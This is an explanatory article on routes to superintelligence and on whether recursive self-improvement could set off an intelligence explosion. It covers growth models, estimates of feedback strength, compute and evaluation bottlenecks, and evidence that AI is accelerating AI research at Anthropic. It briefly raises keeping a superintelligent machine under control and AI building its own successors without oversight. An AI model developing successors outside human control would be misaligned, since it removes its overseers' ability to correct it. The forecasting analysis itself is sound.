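# Recursive self-improvement and the other routes to superintelligence

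## What are superintelligence and an intelligence explosion?

Superintelligence is intelligence far above the human level across almost all cognitive tasks, including those that only large groups of experts can handle. No such system exists yet. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability to well past the human level, driven by a feedback loop in which AI gets better at improving AI as it becomes more capable. This is one way of reaching superintelligence, which could also arrive gradually or without machines ever redesigning themselves.

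Most accounts treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a milestone on the way to superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that does about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain. Today's general-purpose models are superhuman at a wider range of tasks. For example, the report cites work in which AI, on its own, found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them. Genewein and colleagues still place current models short of AGI because their abilities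 are not general enough.

The DeepMind report puts numbers on "large groups of experts". It compares an ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole specialised research field or a big corporation, working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI reliably outperforms them in perhaps a tenth of the time. Without the 2010 limit, the human team could spend its first years building a superintelligence and then hand over the problem, so no machine could ever meet the definition.

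Older definitions are looser. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a chapter-by-chapter guide to the book). Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, required a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Neither definition mentions organisations, so a machine that outperformed every individual scientist but not a well-run laboratory could plausibly meet Bostrom's definition, though it would fail DeepMind's.

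None of these boundaries is sharp. Genewein and colleagues use a theoretical measure, the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every computable task and gives simpler tasks more weight. On that measure, intelligence is a continuum, with AGI and ASI as regions along it and AIXI, a mathematically defined ideal agent that no computer could run, at the top. Real systems will be more uneven than the theory suggests, far ahead of people at some tasks while still behind at others.

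### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. One of them, speed superintelligence, does what a human mind does, but much faster. His example, quoted in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to think as the original did. Running at ten thousand times biological speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

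A collective superintelligence is a group of many lesser minds organised so that together they far outperform any thinking system that exists now. Companies and academic fields are familiar examples of human collective intelligence, and a corporation staffed by millions of AGI copies might be a collective superintelligence. Such a group does best on problems that can be split into parts for its members to solve separately. Adding members helps less with other tasks. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a person running at ten times normal speed, who finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only slightly sooner than one.

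Quality superintelligence is harder to picture, since it means thinking that humans cannot manage in practice. The usual comparison is between people and other animals. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, said in an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* that his dog would rather he did not leave the house alone in the morning, but has not figured out how to stop him. The dog would probably still not find a way if it had more time or other dogs to help.

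Bostrom thought each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. For instance, a fast mind could spend its extra time designing a better kind of mind. So the form matters most for what a system can do early on. DeepMind's definition doesn't depend on the form, and a single ASI may consist of millions of instances working in parallel.

### Why software has the advantage

All three forms look easier to reach in software than in brains. Part of the reason is hardware. Bostrom's figures, as *Superintelligence 5* gives them, make electronic components ten million times faster than neurons and the signals between them about two million times faster, and a designer can keep adding components where a skull cannot. The rest comes from a mind being a program. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that grow as computers improve:

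- Input and output. Current models already take in several books in seconds.
- Thinking speed. More computing power can run a chain of reasoning faster or run many chains at once, though the returns may diminish.
- Memory. Working memory can be far larger than a person's, and current systems have memorised large parts of the internet.
- Independence from any one machine. A program can move to a faster or more efficient computer, possibly while it is still running.
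- Exact copying. A copy includes what the system has learned as well as its design, and operators can back it up, pause it or start a thousand more.
- Shared learning. One copy can replay another's recorded experience. Where the copies are alike, they can pool the raw adjustments that training makes to a model.

Of an AI system's advantages, copying is the least like anything people can do. A company that has trained one excellent AI system can run as many copies as its computers can handle, while a hospital has to train each excellent surgeon separately.

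Brains may also have some advantages over machines. Their analogue computation could in principle be more energy-efficient. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who thinks humans benefit from communicating through a narrow channel because it forces them to build deep internal models and abstractions. Machines with wide channels may never need to do this. Models seem to learn many human abstractions from training on human writing, but nobody yet knows whether that is enough.

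Some routes to superintelligence would provide more of these advantages than others. An emulated brain would have most of them because it is software, but a person with better genes would have none.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion. It takes up a few lines of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and with the iteration spelled out it runs like this:

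1. Suppose someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So the machine can design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.
4. That machine is in the same position with respect to its own successor, and so on down the line.

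Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He expected this machine by 2000, which was too early, but his guess that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry has held up well.

The fourth step is only implicit in what he wrote, and it depends on an unstated premise. Steps one to three produce a single improvement. An explosion requires improvements to continue without shrinking, so each one must be at least as easy to make as the one before. Chalmers made this premise explicit as the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

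How far self-improvement goes depends on the size of the gain in each generation. If every machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the forty-ninth successor is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original machine. Chalmers, looking for ways the thesis could fail, considers a case in which a 10 per cent gain yields only a 5 per cent gain next time, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said it would, but intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above where it began.

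Besides diminishing returns, the chain could also break if there is a ceiling on how intelligent any system can be, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has answered the case for scepticism.

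Chalmers gives a partial reply by weakening the thesis. It only has to hold for one type of system over a limited number of steps, say a hundred, as long as those steps add up to superintelligence. The argument also doesn't depend on there being a single thing called intelligence. Programming ability would be enough, if better programmers can build systems that program better still, and if other abilities that people care about rise along with it. This makes the argument harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that the premise is true. Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because whether AI research gets easier or harder as AI improves is an empirical question.

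### By what route, how fast, and whether at all

In a few lines, Good claims that superintelligence will arrive, that it will come from machines designing machines, and that it will arrive explosively. People often accept or reject these claims as a whole, but almost any combination of them could be true.

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation in 2014, Bostrom thought human-level machine intelligence was very likely if science and technology kept advancing, with superintelligence shortly after. He had no strong opinion about when this would happen. He saw several routes that should eventually lead to superintelligence but did not know which would get there first.

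The claim that superintelligence would arrive quickly also needs its own argument. Chalmers proves from his premises that superintelligence follows if nothing stops the sequence. It might be stopped, for example, by a disaster, a lack of motivation or a decision to prevent it. To conclude that superintelligence will come "soon after", he adds the premise that the machines doing the designing will run on hardware much faster than brains.

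He also separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that human-level AI systems take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which time the speed has in theory passed every finite limit, though in practice something physical would intervene first. The machines need not become any more intelligent during this process. Some writers reserve "singularity" for this kind of infinite growth in finite time. Chalmers does not require such growth for an intelligence explosion, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of the feedback, doubts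 that anyone in the field expects it to happen in reality.

Definitions of an intelligence explosion differ on whether they specify the route to superintelligence. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers defined it as a rapid rise to superintelligence "as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent systems in turn". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) included any chain of events by which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. If engineers went from human-level AI to such systems in two years simply by adding chips, that would fit Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition but not Chalmers's.

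### Two lists of routes

Bostrom's book named five routes to superintelligence, and the DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues names four. The lists overlap less than one might expect, mainly because Bostrom was writing before anything like AGI was in sight and asked how any kind of superintelligence might come about, while Genewein and colleagues take AGI as given and ask what could happen next.

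| What improves | Bostrom, 2014 | Genewein and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Artificial intelligence, including AI that improves itself | More computing power, larger models and more data; new methods ("paradigm shifts"); recursive improvement |
| Groups | Networks and organisations | Collectives of many AGI systems |
| Copies of human brains | Whole brain emulation | Not listed |
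| Living people | Biological enhancement; brain–computer interfaces | Not listed |

DeepMind's list omits the human routes and splits the single entry for artificial intelligence into three. The routes on either list can advance at the same time. Genewein and colleagues expect progress on one to boost the others. Bostrom similarly argued that smarter humans would do better computer science, so enhancing human intelligence would lead to machines overtaking humans sooner.

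### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Of the terms in the table, recursive self-improvement (RSI) varies most in meaning from one author to the next. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the AI company Anthropic saw signs of "AI contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself", and said this process is known as recursive self-improvement. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used the term for "an AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". RSI had already begun in the sense Axios used, but Anthropic wrote that RSI in the sense of the June essay had not begun and was not inevitable.

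There are many stages between those two. By Anthropic's own account, its people at first wrote all the code, then pasted in snippets from chatbots. Later, agents edited whole files, and now they run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage, in which the models build and train their successors, is still to come. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, uses RSI to mean an intermediate stage, "the increasing capacity for AI systems to produce code without human supervision". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* deliberately covers the whole range, from cases where "humans are still doing almost all of the work" to cases where AI does all of it. It also counts loops whose gains soon fizzle out, so RSI in this sense may not produce an explosion at all.

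Readers can't interpret a forecast of recursive self-improvement (RSI) without knowing which sense of the term it uses. When Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios there was a more than 60 per cent chance of RSI by the end of 2028, he meant a model that fully trains its successor. RSI in the broad sense has already happened, so forecasting it would be pointless.

The word "self" also needs clarifying. Genewein and colleagues use it to mean that the process feeds back into itself, and intend nothing philosophical by it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it both to an AI that edits its own files and to one that builds an entirely new system. Salvaggio has a more practical worry about where the signal for "better" comes from. If a closed system supplies its own, he expects each pass to amplify the noise, like a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker. Genewein and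 colleagues take a milder view, treating the lack of good tests for superhuman work as one of the most plausible reasons for RSI to stall.

The report also extends the idea beyond genetic RSI, its term for AI that writes better code or designs better chips, to two other kinds. Memetic RSI works through data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go by training on its own games, while its underlying design stayed fixed. Language models could do something similar by using extra computation on hard problems and training the next model on the results. Cooperative RSI works through division of labour. Specialised agents do the same work with fewer resources, and the group puts the freed resources into more agents and finer specialisation. Human societies grew more capable in much this way, but today's AI collectives gain mostly from working in parallel, and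 the report leaves open whether specialisation will ever matter as much for them.

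## How could AI research done by AI set off an explosion?

Good's argument depends on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier or harder. Better AI supplies more research labour, but every discovery leaves harder ones for later. Most recent work on which effect is stronger starts from an equation that an economist wrote with human researchers in mind. This work deals with the software loop, in which AI improves algorithms and training methods while the stock of chips stays the same. This loop could also produce the fastest progress, because it doesn't require building new factories first.

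### Jones's research equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is. Most of the argument about an explosion concerns the two exponents.

- λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because people duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many people.
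- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a team of fixed size could improve technology by the same percentage every year. When β is above 0, that percentage falls as technology advances.

So a fixed number of researchers can't sustain even exponential growth. According to Jones, technology had grown exponentially anyway because it let the population grow, and a larger population did more research. That feedback takes human generations. With AI it could run much faster, since copying a program takes far less time than raising a scientist.

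### Closing the loop

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, explains how economists apply the equation to AI. They let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power, and they assume that AI does all the research. Research labour is then computing power multiplied by efficiency, or L = C · A. Doubling either one doubles the number of AI researchers that can run at once. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

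dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A turns the speed of progress into a growth rate. With computing power fixed, that rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises with every improvement. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, even though AI does all the research and keeps getting better at it.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

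| λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% shorter | 3 months | 45 months |
| 0 | Same length | 6 months | 60 months |
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 21 months | 121 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The loops in the top and bottom rows start at similar speeds, with second doublings that take 5.6 and 6.9 months, but by the tenth doubling the faster loop is running more than six times as fast as the slower one.

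This model describes an increase in AI labour, not in AI intelligence. Ord suggests calling the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He thinks the model may still be useful as a lower bound on what could happen, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and presumably would when that brought greater gains.

### A one-off jump, then the loop

AI progress could speed up a great deal even if the loop is weak. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts from the point when AI can do every task in AI research. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the same chips could run many copies at once. The report estimates that this would probably be hundreds of thousands of copies in 2025, and many millions within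 a few years.

Each of these copies might do less work than a human expert. If the first such systems needed thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people. Efficiency gains would soon reduce that thinking time, though. Forethought estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, and guessed that the new workforce might cut the doubling time to a month or two.

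What happens next depends on the loop, which the report illustrates with a toy model. One AI system writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. Suppose ideas get harder to find, and the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and efficiency in the model reaches infinity after 8 months. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce also doubles each time.

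Forethought measures the strength of the loop with r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. In Jones's symbols, r is λ/β. Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both numbers are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, but their values can differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, Forethought's r is 2 and Ord's is 1.3. From here on, r means Forethought's number.

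AI software can still improve quickly when r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. AI software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year. Forethought very roughly compares this with a year of progress in leading AI systems at the time of its report, including the gains from better chips and higher spending. If r is 3, the doublings after the first month take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and they keep getting shorter until r falls.

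### Estimates of the loop's strength

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI estimated 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For algorithms of all kinds, Forethought divides a typical improvement of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, which gives 4. Forethought advises treating that figure with particular caution. It then allows for gains that these measures miss, such as better fine-tuning and new abilities, and settles on a range of about 1 to 4.

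Other published estimates of r are generally lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). Davidson and Houlden estimate 1.2 for computer vision (0.4 to 3.6). Erdil and colleagues found 0.83 for computer chess (0.53 to 1.12), which would mean a fizzle.

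Most of these central estimates are above 1, but in Tadepalli's comparison only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. All the estimates also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from the extra computing power. Forethought lowers its own range to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop with fixed hardware. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either an explosion or a fizzle.

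### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter generations

In the example with λ−β at 0.1, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 90 months. Physical limits would stop this long before then. But Ord found that the mathematics also changes once the model includes the time feedback takes.

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, so that each gain immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, a better training method adds nothing to the research workforce until somebody has trained a model with it. For example, if a system's capability starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate equal to its square, it becomes infinite after one unit of time. If the gains instead arrive in steps one unit apart, capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million on the fifth step. This is faster than any exponential, but capability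 is finite at every step.

The quantity that decides the matter is the generation time, which is how long one turn of the loop takes. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
2. The gains from all those generations add up without limit.

Solomonoff's speed explosion meets both conditions. Its doublings of computing speed take two years, then one, then half a year, and so on, and together they never take more than four years. If they instead took two years, then one, then two-thirds of a year, a half, two-fifths, and so on, the total would eventually pass any number of years, and speed would never become infinite. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that an explosion can happen even if speed grows more slowly than by doubling with each generation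 of machines. Speed that rises with the square of the number of generations is enough, but a linear rise is too slow.

The size of each gain matters surprisingly little to whether capability reaches infinity. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the generation time shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of turns so far, and each turn multiplies capability by two to the power of its current value. In the second, the generation time shrinks as 1/n^1.01, and each turn adds only 1/n to capability. Capability grows extremely fast in the first loop but never reaches infinity, while in the second it does so in a finite time.

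Each generation of AI needs a long training run, which Forethought sees as a source of delay more than a barrier. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could make each run three times shorter and still train a system with ten times as much effective compute (physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). Forethought says that runs could approach zero length as long as each is somewhat shorter than the last. By Ord's theorem, that isn't enough for infinite growth, because the runs also have to shorten quickly enough.

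Ord also expects a limit to how short the feedback loops can get. Some take only seconds, as when an AI system rewrites its own scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). But a fixed model can improve its scaffolding only so far. Designing better pretraining takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades.

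If generation time has a floor, the explosion Ord finds plausible has four phases. At first, AI progress is exponential, at a rate set by human researchers. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls towards machine speed and the growth rate keeps rising. Once the generation time stops falling, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, growth levels off as AI approaches a ceiling, which could be set by the laws of physics, the type of chip or algorithm in use, or a lack of suitable training data. By default, then, growth is very fast but finite, and it tends towards infinity only in a special case.

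If a measure of AI capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, its growth would be faster than exponential but would not be heading for infinity on any particular date. Shrinking doubling times don't show that growth is heading for infinity on a particular date either, because they can fall towards zero just from each step getting bigger. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

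None of this makes the software loop safe. Ord points out that even without explosive growth, a steady tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade's worth of progress every year.

### More researchers or better ones

Another weakness of the substitution L = C · A is that it treats quantity as a replacement for quality. Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, observes that in such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. People who have worked in research are unlikely to believe this.

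Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much AI gets done on the tasks it can do with a given amount of computing power. Tasks are complements, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. The number of human researchers and chips stays fixed.

Suppose AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks, and its efficiency is improving quickly but its capability has stalled. AI labor for those tasks becomes almost unlimited, and people concentrate on the remaining tenth. If more work on one task can't make up for less on another, research can go at most ten times as fast as it did with people alone, however many copies of the AI are running. If tasks can partly substitute for each other, the limit is higher, at around 370 times with the degree of substitution that Tadepalli takes as a baseline. In either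 case, only automating more tasks can raise the limit.

Now suppose AI becomes more capable but not more efficient. It learns to do more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so each task gets less computing power. Total research can't exceed what the human researchers and the chips could do together, and neither is growing. Efficiency gains are the only source of additional researchers, as population growth was for Jones.

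An explosion therefore needs gains in both efficiency and capability, and the slower of the two sets the pace. Efficiency rises as A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as A^(−μ). The parameter σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another, with 0 meaning not at all. An explosion happens if and only if λη/β and λμ/((1−σ)β) are both above 1. The first ratio is Forethought's r, applied to the cost of running models rather than training them. When Tadepalli puts recent data into the model, the capability ratio is comfortably above 1 and the efficiency ratio is almost exactly 1.

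This model is more realistic than Forethought's about the period when people still do part of the work, which researchers can observe. It is less suited to what comes afterwards, because some human-only work always remains in it, and an AI with better judgement than any person about which research to pursue counts only as a more efficient worker. Tadepalli's equations are also continuous, so their explosions run to infinity, and Ord's point about generation time applies to them too.

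### Do ideas get harder to find too fast?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find as research proceeds, like fish in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. The productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years or so, held over that period because companies kept putting in more labour and money. Thorstad doesn't think AI researchers would escape this problem, since the difficulty comes from the ideas that remain to be found, whoever is looking for them.

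He is right about the trend, but every model in this section already includes it as β. An explosion depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than the research workforce grows. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort had to double only about four times to offset an eighteenfold fall in productivity. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded about five doublings of transistors. If the transistors had been doing the research, progress would have accelerated dramatically even as productivity fell. Forethought cites similar figures for computing hardware, with an r of about 5 to 7, though it warns that they may be somewhat too high.

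Thorstad has a better case on how long such a process can last. The intelligence explosion he criticises would have to continue over many orders of magnitude. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Even a mild decline in research productivity adds up over that many rounds of improvement. Trends that look explosive have ended before. A well-known 1960 model, fitted to rapid world population growth, implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

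Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Bostrom's evidence. Bostrom expected AI to be easy to improve, partly because a system trained on a small amount of text could go on to learn from something like the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that such gains are real and may come quickly. But a system can make the gain from first reading the library only once, and an explosion needs a long series of improvements.

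Forethought agrees that r must fall eventually, reaching zero at the limit of what a fixed set of chips can do. The disagreement is about how far away that limit is. Forethought expects the first AI able to automate AI research to have used orders of magnitude more computation in training than a human brain uses growing up, which suggests that much better learning methods are possible. Human ability also varies widely, and there is no obvious reason why the best software should be only slightly better than people. These are good reasons to expect room for improvement, but they don't show that r would stay above 1 as AI improves. Ord's analysis supports Thorstad on this point, because measurements over a limited period can't establish whether growth will keep accelerating. A loop that made AI a hundred times as efficient and then petered out would fit the evidence on both sides.

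Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in performance. For chess, at least, the gains are linear because ratings use a logarithmic scale. As Ord explains, a program whose rating rises linearly has exponentially rising odds of beating a given opponent. Chess ratings are also a poor measure for the software loop, where the relevant quantity is how much sooner the next improvement arrives.

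### Experiments need chips

AI researchers, human or artificial, learn a lot by training models and seeing how well they work, which takes computing power. An efficiency gain can double the number of artificial researchers overnight, but it does not add any chips for their experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this using a standard economic measure, the elasticity of substitution. It is high if a laboratory can make up for less computing power with more researchers, and zero if it needs the two in fixed proportions, so that more of one alone is useless. In their baseline model, thinking was a good substitute for computing power, so the loop could accelerate with a fixed supply of chips. When they allowed for the growing computing power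 needed for experiments on the largest systems, the elasticity came out near zero, in which case the loop stalls unless the supply of chips grows too. They had limited data on wages and research computing, and they present the work as a first estimate.

So the answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, each efficiency gain they find lets them run more experiments on the same chips. Halving the computing power needed to train a small model, for example, lets them train twice as many. But if a useful experiment needs a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run, and that run takes all the laboratory's chips, the laboratory can never run more than ten experiments at a time, however good its software becomes and however many AI researchers it has.

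Forethought leans towards the view that small experiments could be enough. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. An enormous AI workforce could also waste less computing power by looking for bugs before starting a run, stopping the run as soon as the important results are in, and comparing every result with all earlier ones. It could also concentrate on improvements that need little computing power, such as better prompts and scaffolding. These replies are plausible, but Forethought also gives a reason to doubt them. In the past, each increase in computing power may have opened up a fresh set of easy discoveries that only work at the new scale. With a fixed supply of chips there would be no new scale, and ideas could get harder to find much faster than the historical figures imply.

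Ho and Whitfill show that if computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research output and labour for the rest, the returns to adding labour alone fall by a factor of about three. Their estimate of 1.89 for language models would then drop to roughly 0.6, well below the level needed for an explosion. They propose testing this with experiments, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress. This would be better evidence than any reanalysis of past data, because labour and computing power grew together and their effects were hard to separate.

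*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) lists three uses of computing power that could each hold the loop back: running experiments, running the AI researchers and training new models. It adds human labour as a fourth possible bottleneck, for as long as AI can do only parts of the research process. If a company has a fixed stock of chips, running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for their experiments. Tadepalli's model includes only the chips that run the researchers, so it could make an explosion look more likely than it is. Building more chips would relieve the shortage, but the loop would then depend on hardware as well as software.

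### Can anyone tell whether AI is improving?

A self-improvement loop can only build on improvements that a person or an automatic test can recognise. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or code. Ord thinks performance may plateau where no such check exists. With current designs and training methods, even unlimited computing power might not make a system good at work that nothing can grade reliably.

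The software loop in its simplest form largely avoids this problem, because a company can check whether a model has become more efficient by seeing whether it reaches the same score with less computing power. Much of AI research can be graded this way, so the loop might run for a long time on efficiency gains alone. But it could produce AI that is thousands of times cheaper to run and far better at everything with a clear score, yet no better than people at judging a legal strategy or choosing a worthwhile scientific question. Such AI would not meet the previous section's definitions of superintelligence.

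Some popular measures could go to infinity without AI becoming superintelligent. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake, which becomes infinite if the system reaches 100 per cent accuracy on one kind of task. He sees a similar problem with the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR based on how long people need for the tasks that an AI can complete half the time. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the sort of computer work in METR's tests. It might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

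Evaluation also takes time, which could slow the loop even where good tests exist. To find out whether a new model can manage a long research project, a company has to let it finish one. Such tests add to the generation time and may be among the hardest parts of it to shorten. Companies that skip them risk building the next model on a change that only looked like an improvement.

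## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI already helps with much of AI research, and at one leading company it has probably sped up progress considerably. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which opened its internal records to the evaluation organisation METR in autumn 2026. Google DeepMind studied its own records at about the same time and found no significant speed-up. Neither result settles whether an intelligence explosion will follow, because a feedback loop too weak to cause one can still speed up research a great deal.

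### Anthropic's doubled pace

Staff from METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw test scores for unreleased models, records of how much more efficient training had become, computing budgets, headcounts, code volumes and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key staff.

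The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmark tests into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment share this view, though they still disagree about how to interpret the evidence.

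Some of the acceleration shows up only in models the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7, but it was published with Haiku 5.5 and left out the newest systems. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

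A faster pace may have causes other than AI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Benjamin Todd thought it was too early to tell whether a lasting acceleration had begun, and saw extra training compute as a rival explanation. METR, which had the records to check this, is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though METR considers this number very uncertain. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace has gone from 1 to 2, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI's help. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

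Progress has sped up before for other reasons. In its note on AI capabilities progress, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024. That was roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and well before AI agents could do much research. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace on its own. If Anthropic found another such method in 2025, it might explain some of the speed-up that METR credits to AI. METR looked for other explanations like this and still favours AI as the cause, but the public can't follow its reasoning in detail.

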